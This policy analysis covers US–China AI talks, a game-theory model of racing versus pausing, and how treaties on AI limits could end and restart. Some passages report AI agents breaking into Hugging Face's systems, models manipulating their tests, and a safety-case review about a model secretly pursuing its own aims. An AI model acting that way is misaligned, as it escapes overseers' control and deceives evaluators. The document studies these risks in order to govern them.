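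In September, US and Chinese trade negotiators held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents during the negotiations. Chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

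Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. The seventh item in China's official list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". According to the list, the two governments scheduled the next exchange for November and promised a communication channel for AI incidents.

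The White House instead announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which doesn't appear in Xinhua's list. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, not only for systems that greatly exceed the best humans. Any later agreement on "super intelligence" would need to define the term to make clear whether it covered today's models.

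Describing the dialogue's agenda in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest step toward a testing agreement. A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

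Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

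These accounts don't contradict each other, but only Bessent's includes a commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the commitment would work. It would go further than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would only restrict how armed forces use AI, so companies could still build whatever they like.

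It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce, and doesn't mention a new AI agreement. The summit's technology theme includes "supporting super intelligence", according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), which gives no indication that the hosts plan to restrain it.

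### What else have governments proposed or done?

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. So far it is a set of principles covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It could develop into a testing agreement if the independent checks became compulsory and could stop a model.

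In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel may not tell governments what to do. They could help countries agree on the evidence, but neither can restrict a developer. The Trump administration has opposed giving international bodies more power. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts to put AI under centralised international control.

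Both countries have also acted alone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models online and would exempt technology that developers have already published.

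| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it slow frontier development? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September; November round unconfirmed | No |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September; procedures not public | No |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Announced by Bessent; missing from Xinhua's account | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Not as proposed |
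| UN panel and dialogue | Created in 2025, without power over developers | No |
| US chip rule | In force since 19 November | Yes, in China |
| Chinese export controls | Draft | Not directly; they restrict transfers abroad |

The only measure here that clearly slows frontier AI is one the United States imposed on China. That measure makes China's cooperation harder to get, but also gives the United States something to bargain with.

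### Why would a country race if it feared superintelligence?

A common objection to a moratorium on superintelligence is that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to show when this is true. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the algebra.

In their game, two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that pauses makes its technology as safe as possible, and can still be the first to build superintelligence. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both. Four other quantities affect the choice:

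- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 a safe win by either state is equally good for both.
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. If C is 4, losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, extra speed is less likely to decide who wins.

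If the winner takes everything, a state's payoff is:

chance of a safe win − C × chance of a catastrophe

Suppose the states are equal and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82%. Since 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, it has about a 69% chance of a safe win and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formula to three values of C.

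| What the state and its rival do | Safe win | Catastrophe | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 | Payoff if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 69% | 12% | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 18% | 12% | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 43% | 15% | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the objection is right. A state that races gets 0.57 instead of 0.50 if its rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if its rival races. Both states therefore race, even though both would be better off if both paused.

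When C is 4, a state would rather pause if its rival pauses (0.50 instead of 0.20) but race if its rival races (−0.18 instead of −0.31). Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both states want to pause together, but each needs confidence that the other will pause too. Inspections would help most in this case, because neither state wants to cheat if it believes that the other is complying.

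Racing against a paused rival raises the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 12.3 points. Racing is therefore no longer worthwhile once C reaches about 1.6 (19.5/12.3), meaning a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

A state would have to fear catastrophe much more to hold back when its rival is already racing. The rival's project is dangerous whether or not the state joins the race, so joining adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe but about 24 points to the chance of a safe win. A state would pause alone only if C were at least 8.9.

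A government that thinks superintelligence could kill its whole population might easily put C above 1.6, but one that expects a costly accident might not. The result depends on what leaders believe, and Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They cite expert warnings, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. They also cite the 2023 US executive order, but Trump revoked it, so their evidence is weaker for the United States.

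A moratorium looks better in the game than it would in reality, because the game assumes that a pause removes all the risk and that neither state can cheat in secret. The game also leaves out testing and pacing, which the two states might prefer to either choice in the game. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding such an option in future work.

### Would China accept second place?

China's main reason to refuse a mutual pause is that it is behind, and a game between equals leaves this out. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show how high C must be before each state would join a pause.

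| Situation | Leader joins if C is at least | Follower joins if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The states are equal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The leader would win 73% of the time if both paused | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| The leader would win 88% of the time if both paused | Any value | 3.6 |
| As above, but with half the winner's advantage | Any value | 1.3 |
| The states are equal, but uncertainty is twice as high | 0.8 | 0.8 |

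A side with a large lead can easily agree to pause, because it would probably win anyway. The follower has little to lose by racing, because it would have only a 12% chance of winning if it paused. It would have to fear a catastrophe more than twice as much as a rival in an even race would before it agreed to stop.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an essay by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), makes a similar argument. It argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress so that China prefers a mutual deal. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", presents this as an exchange.

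In the game, the leader's threat to throttle the follower works only if the leader would hold off when the follower pauses. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and that C is 2. Without throttling, pausing is worth 0.12 to the follower and racing is worth 0.21, so it races. If the leader would respond to racing by throttling the follower enough to widen the gap by half, racing would be worth only 0.10, so the follower would pause. But if the leader would throttle the follower even if it paused, pausing would be worth 0.05 and racing would still be worth 0.10, so the follower would race.

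American policy currently looks more like the last case. The United States already restricts China's chips and kept those restrictions out of the September talks. To turn them into the kind of leverage Salib wants, it would have to tell China which restrictions it would lift and what China would have to do in return. China would also need confidence that a later president would keep the bargain.

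Some evidence suggests that throttling can work. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect a year or more between major models, twice the present gap, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This suggests that Chinese companies value rented computing power and that an offer to restore it could appeal to them.

But chip restrictions become less effective as China builds alternatives. Bessent told CNBC that China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but was ordering few because it wanted to develop its own chips, AsiaOne reports. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has time to use its leverage. However, China could retaliate with its controls on rare-earth minerals, which it expanded in October 2025 before suspending the new rules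 in a trade truce.

In the table, halving the winner's advantage has a larger effect than making the two states equal. Governments might reduce the winner's advantage by sharing profits, medical advances or access to the best models, and by promising not to use a lead for military coercion. Promises about military power would be hard to believe, so sharing would probably have to begin before the agreement could do much to limit development.

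The kind of limit also affects whether each country would accept it. The United States would probably prefer an equal waiting period, because it would preserve the American lead. China would probably prefer a ceiling on capability, because it could then catch up. An agreement might need to combine the two, with China allowed to approach the ceiling at an agreed speed.

### What do the two governments say they want?

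Bessent sees the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. In May, Lawder quoted him as saying that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews.

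Bessent may be right that the lead made China willing to talk. But if the administration won't accept a limit that reduces the lead, China has little reason to accept one that preserves it. The lead is also little help if an American model escapes control, so the administration's position depends partly on thinking that loss of control is unlikely. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). In the game, a leader with such views would put very little weight on a catastrophe and would therefore race.

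China's official statements are friendlier to cooperation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in May that the two countries, as the leading AI powers, needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. In late September, a spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Xi has said several times this year that AI should remain under human control.

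None of these statements includes a call for anyone to slow down. "Human control" could mean testing every frontier model before release, or only requiring an officer to approve a missile strike. Xi and Burnham both use the phrase and Bessent says something similar, so it would be an easy starting point for a declaration. A useful agreement would have to specify what a developer must do when it can't show that a model is under control.

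Chinese commentators tend to connect AI safety with chips, two issues that American negotiators have tried to keep separate. A commentary on the May summit from Fudan University in Shanghai begins with export controls and calls advanced chips a critical foundation for AI. It describes the two governments as looking for "a realistic and manageable pathway for long-term dialogue", a cautious aim that falls well short of a treaty.

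Other Chinese commentators are more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and analysts attributed Washington's interest in the September talks to fear that China was gaining an advantage, especially after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more American restrictions and thought these would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. To them, an American proposal to slow down could look like an attempt to stop China just as it catches up.

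Who takes part in the dialogue may also matter. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 as mismatched, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. This year's talks began among trade officials, who are better placed to bargain over chips than to judge whether a model is dangerous. They have been told to leave chips out of the talks.

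### Could they agree on when to stop?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former Israeli financial regulator, proposes that the two countries set aside most of their differences. They are unlikely to agree soon on censorship, surveillance or the military use of AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological disaster. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must do when one appears.

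The warning signs could include:

- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- a sharp improvement in dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- an unusual increase in the use of computing power
- development methods that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing

Companies would have to slow or pause specified work before reaching a dangerous capability if a warning sign showed that it was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough that each government would prefer to comply.

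This has an advantage over an agreed pace. Governments that think the danger is remote can sign because they expect the brake to stay off, while those that think it is close can sign because they expect the brake to work. They only have to agree on what would count as evidence, which is easier than agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Several of the warning signs may already have appeared. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks between March and October, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. If those changes are enough to trigger the brake, signing the pact means slowing down at once, which the United States doesn't want to do. Otherwise, negotiators must choose a higher threshold, and each side will prefer one that its rival will reach first.

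The pact would also need measurements that both governments accepted. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that these would be difficult to develop for research automation. The two governments could begin with signs that are easier to measure, such as the size of training runs and confirmed escapes, and add research automation once evaluators can measure it reliably. Defining a serious incident would be a place to start, because an incident channel needs that definition anyway.

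Wagman's pact and Salib's threat could be combined. Shared warning signs would define what China and the United States had to do, and an offer to relax chip restrictions would give China a reason to agree. However, relaxing the restrictions would also shorten the American lead and give China more computing power to use if it broke the agreement.

### Do voters want a limit?

In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. The Future of Life Institute's poll from the year before had the same figure, but its question was about superintelligence. The newer result is most consistent with support for pacing AI development. It doesn't show that 64% would support a halt, or would want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones continued.

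Roussel and colleagues cite 2023 polls in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause human extinction. About 60% supported a call for a six-month pause, but the pause never happened. Majority support hasn't been enough so far, probably because few people cared about the issue as much as they cared about prices or immigration.

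Public opinion could matter more if a visible accident or widespread job losses made AI a higher priority for voters. Even then, it would affect the two countries differently, because American voters can replace a president or Congress while China's leaders don't face competitive elections. American opinion can therefore help a deal mainly by making the United States a more willing and reliable partner.

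Trump could begin by making a political agreement with Xi without a Senate vote, as he did with the incident channel. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of senators, so it would be harder to conclude, but it would give China better evidence that both parties supported the commitment.

### What could change the two governments' positions?

An accident is the most obvious thing that could lead the United States and China to accept more. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over the summer, and in September the United States proposed the alert system. The timing suggests the incident may have helped, though the talks were already planned. If it did, a real escape led to a way of sending warnings but not to a limit on AI development. A more damaging incident might lead to more, especially if both governments could examine the evidence, but it could instead increase suspicion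 if one country's model caused damage in the other.

Better evidence of danger could have a similar effect without an accident. Leaders who won't accept a company's warning might accept a result that American and Chinese scientists had reproduced together. Sharing test methods, as Bessent proposed, could be a first step. It would work best if the scientists could also report unwelcome findings to political leaders, which is less certain while both governments treat AI as a competition.

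Technical progress could push governments in the other direction. When nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, states may gain little by racing. In the game, doubling the uncertainty halves the harm at which equal states would agree to pause. As AI takes over more research, superintelligence will look more achievable, and leaders will need to be more afraid before they give up the chance to build it first. Rising fear and falling uncertainty may therefore offset each other.

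A narrower gap would also have mixed effects. China might be more willing to stop once it was no longer clearly behind, and the United States would lose its main reason for thinking it could manage the danger alone. In the game, a mutual pause is easiest between equals. But Gan's model, which includes secret cheating, suggests that an agreement would fail sooner if China relied less on American ideas. The best time to negotiate may be while China can still gain from what the United States has to offer.

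Given their present positions, the two governments might accept shared testing methods, a common definition of serious incidents and perhaps advance notice of unusually large training runs. These measures would not weaken either side's competitive position much. A binding limit on development would require a larger change. The United States would have to be willing to trade away part of its lead, and China would have to believe that stopping would not leave it permanently in second place.

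## When and how would the limits be lifted?

Before signing a limit on AI, a government would want to know how the limit could end. A limit with no end might mean giving up more advanced AI forever, which few governments would accept. But if the limit ended too easily, it would delay AI development and add little safety. China would also want to know whether it would still be behind when development resumed. Finke observes that writers on AI agreements have concentrated on the restrictions and said little about ending them, and that some people see the lack of consensus on this as a barrier to any agreement.

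A right to leave can make states more willing to join an agreement. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons from earlier research. The right to leave insures a state against other members leaving or circumstances changing, and a long notice period protects it from members who might leave suddenly to gain an advantage. These aims conflict because the insurance works best when the notice period is short.

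### How do existing treaties end?

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None contains a condition for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. The table compares some of these treaties with the Chemical Weapons Convention and two proposals for AI.

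| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years or so | Two years | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea, though many members dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States, in 2002 |
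| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | 90 days | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus an extension of up to five | Three months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
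| MIRI's draft | Unlimited | 12 months, and the state gives up its AI chips | – |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Four months | – |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties could end an agreement that has no exit clause if they all consented. One party could also try to leave by arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this argument might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

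The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance. The notice period was supposed to give the Council time to deal with any threat to peace.

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but suspended it during negotiations with the United States, on the last day of the three-month notice period. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, it argued that it had already served its notice and didn't need to give it again. It also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS, 2003). The Security Council had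 one day to respond, and the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* found that the Council was still ignoring the matter two years later. The Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right to leave is not unconditional, but North Korea left anyway. An AI agreement could at least close the loophole by requiring a state that revives an old withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period. Negotiators should also plan for a state that cheats and then leaves because of it, a danger that the American official Horn (2005) raised with the treaty's members in *NPT Article X*. Otherwise, a government whose secret data centre had just been discovered could announce its withdrawal and keep running it.

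MIRI's draft requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during the 12 months' notice. Other countries may still act against that state after it leaves if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A small country might comply under pressure, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so, since a government that had decided to resume AI development would need those chips.

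Finke's four-month notice period addresses a different concern. If a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Among 86 international agreements, this notice period would be at the 28th percentile in length.

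The calculation applies to a limit near today's frontier. Under a lower cap of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider would need only about 1,000 H100s for a month, and could probably install them much faster. Four months also leaves little time for politics to change. Because the Paris Agreement's exit process was slow, President Trump's first withdrawal took effect only in November 2020, and the United States rejoined 107 days later under President Biden.

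### What should a condition for lifting the limits achieve?

Finke assumes a cap on training compute that rises in steps, and calls whatever triggers an increase a "relaxation condition". A good one would have four properties, which Finke ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: it is met only when the dangers have really become manageable, even if companies try hard to meet it without making AI safer.
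2. Preservation of sovereignty: governments keep enough control over their own affairs to be willing to stay.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. The American and Chinese governments do not seem nearly that worried today. Less worried governments would care more about the last three properties, so they would probably prefer a fixed date or an easy right to leave.

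| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
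| Conditions that a new organisation sets later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects of AI. Some of Finke's other grades look generous. For example, a condition based on incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although having few incidents under the limits would be weak evidence of what would happen without them. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, so negotiators would have to decide how many were acceptable. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately.

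Finke recommends that the limits last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The member states would then have to accept the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to do research and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would put the limits before the research because AI moves too fast to delay them.

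This would let the organisation see how safety research progressed under the limits before it decided what to require. But nobody can assess the design's accuracy, which Finke ranks as the most important property, because nobody knows what the organisation would propose. By the fifth year, each government would also have a better idea of which conditions favoured it. Governments would probably find it easier to agree at signing on who decides and what happens in a deadlock, and leave only the technical details until later.

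### Who would decide that AI was safe enough?

A fixed end date is easy for rivals to accept because nobody has to judge when the limits should end. Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for instance, delays superintelligence until 2040. But reaching the date wouldn't show that lifting the limits was safe. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to press for an end.

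Governments would learn more from a technical result, which scientists in both countries could try to reproduce. Finke considers several candidates, including mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements and a complete explanation of a model's outputs in terms of concepts that people can understand. Both are far off. Developers could show sooner that a model resists misuse, but tests of this can easily give false confidence. In one experiment that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Even if a model passed, its developers would have shown only that it was hard to misuse, not that people could control it.

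A safety case for a developer's next model could combine several kinds of evidence, and independent assessors could look for flaws in it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm a model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that its tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

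Six reviewers, working about a day a week for three months, found important gaps. They pointed out that severe harm doesn't require stealth. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and its tests gave only weak support for the claim that Gemini lacked the relevant abilities in real use. It was unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case to approve the model, so the reviewers may have held a research exercise to a stricter standard than DeepMind intended. Still, a small team with little help from the company found problems that would matter a great deal in deciding whether to restart.

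A safety case also goes out of date. DeepMind relied on the absence of certain abilities, but developers are trying to give their models many of those abilities, so each new model would need a new case.

Governments deciding on a restart would also have to judge a model before anyone had trained it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. They note that aerospace engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, as well as by testing. A safety case for a restart would need to explain how the developer planned to train the model, what it would check during training and what would make it stop. Without that, the safety case could become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision.

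The assessors would need access to confidential information, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends for audits of AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that assessors must be independent and that developers must answer for how they respond to the findings. Companies already allow some of this access. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and a revised version the following month.

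Neither country would readily trust the other's assessors, so each country's scientists could write the case against the other's model. Stephen Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Gemini was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, and rival scientists would already have a motive to do the same. Rival scientists might also invent objections to delay a competitor, so the rules should require each objection to name a specific failure that the developer could test for.

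Votes and public consent are better ways to decide how much risk to accept than to measure it. Finke notes that governments might disagree with an expert council because they were more or less cautious, or worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI. If governments voted themselves, they could take these differences into account, but each might vote according to whether it expected to win the race that followed the lifting of the limits. Americans could use Congress to express the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence asks for, but the United States would have no good way to tell whether Chinese citizens had freely agreed. Public consent would therefore work better as a requirement each country sets for itself.

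### What if the two countries disagree after five years?

Suppose the United States and China have halted frontier training for five years. American researchers have developed a way to monitor a model's reasoning, and the United States says this meets the conditions for a restart. China replies that nobody has tried the method on a model stronger than those built before the halt. The objection is reasonable, but China is also behind and may expect to lose a race. American negotiators can't tell which reason matters more to China.

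| Exit design | What happens next |
|---|---|
| No exit clause | The halt continues unless China consents or the United States can show a fundamental change of circumstances |
| Fixed end date | Both countries may restart, however weak the evidence |
| Finke's proposal | The limits apparently lapse, because an extension needs agreement |
| MIRI's draft | The halt continues, because China can veto any change |
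| Agreed technical test | Both countries run the test, and the halt ends if the method passes, even if China still has doubts |
| Safety case before a joint panel | The panel may split along national lines, so the rule for a tie decides |
| Public consent in both countries | The halt continues until each government accepts the other's evidence of support |

In most of these designs, whether the limits are lifted depends less on the evidence than on what happens if countries fail to agree. If the limits then expire, the country that wants to restart does not need to persuade its rival. But if they stay in force, the country that wants to wait can demand concessions on chips or trade in return for its consent.

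An easy right to withdraw would override most of these rules. Under an NPT-style clause, each state decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. If the clause required four months' notice, the United States could respond to a Chinese veto by withdrawing, so the veto would delay a restart by only that long.

A compromise would be to continue the limits automatically for a year while a joint panel investigated the disagreement. The agreement could allow two such extensions. After that, the limits would loosen in stages unless the objecting country had identified a failure that the other country couldn't fix.

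### How could development restart in stages?

Governments could not safely return to the old compute limit, because algorithms might have improved during the halt. Suppose the best model before the halt took 10^27 FLOP to train. If efficiency had improved threefold a year for five years, training an equally capable model would now take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At tenfold a year, it would take 10^22. If a ban on research had worked perfectly, it would still take 10^27. Developers would therefore have to start with small models to find out how much capability a given amount of compute now produced.

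| Stage | What developers could do | What they would need to show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train small models in jointly monitored data centres | How capability now grows with compute |
| 2 | Train a model as capable as the best one from before the halt | That the safety methods developed during the halt work on it |
| 3 | Train a somewhat stronger model, but only to study it | A safety case that answers the other country's objections |
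| 4 | Use that model for AI research, and later release it | A period of use without a serious incident |

Developers would then repeat the last two stages with a higher limit. The size of each step would matter as much as the number of checks. One round of review for DeepMind's safety case took three months, so two rounds would take about six. If each six-month step tripled effective compute, compute would grow ninefold a year, not much slower than the fifteenfold it might grow without limits. If each step doubled it, compute would grow fourfold a year.

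Governments could lower the limit again after a bad result, but they couldn't be sure of deleting a model once copies had spread. Each new model's weights should therefore stay inside the monitored data centre until the fourth stage. Both countries should also be free to begin each stage on the same day, because the response window shrinks as computing power grows and even a short head start could eventually matter.

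In the example, the third stage would test China's objection by trying the American monitoring method on a stronger model. If the method failed, the limit would return to its second-stage level. China would also gain from allowing the restart, because the second stage would let its developers catch up with the best American model from before the halt. In exchange for an earlier restart, the United States would have to accept a smaller lead than it had when the halt began.
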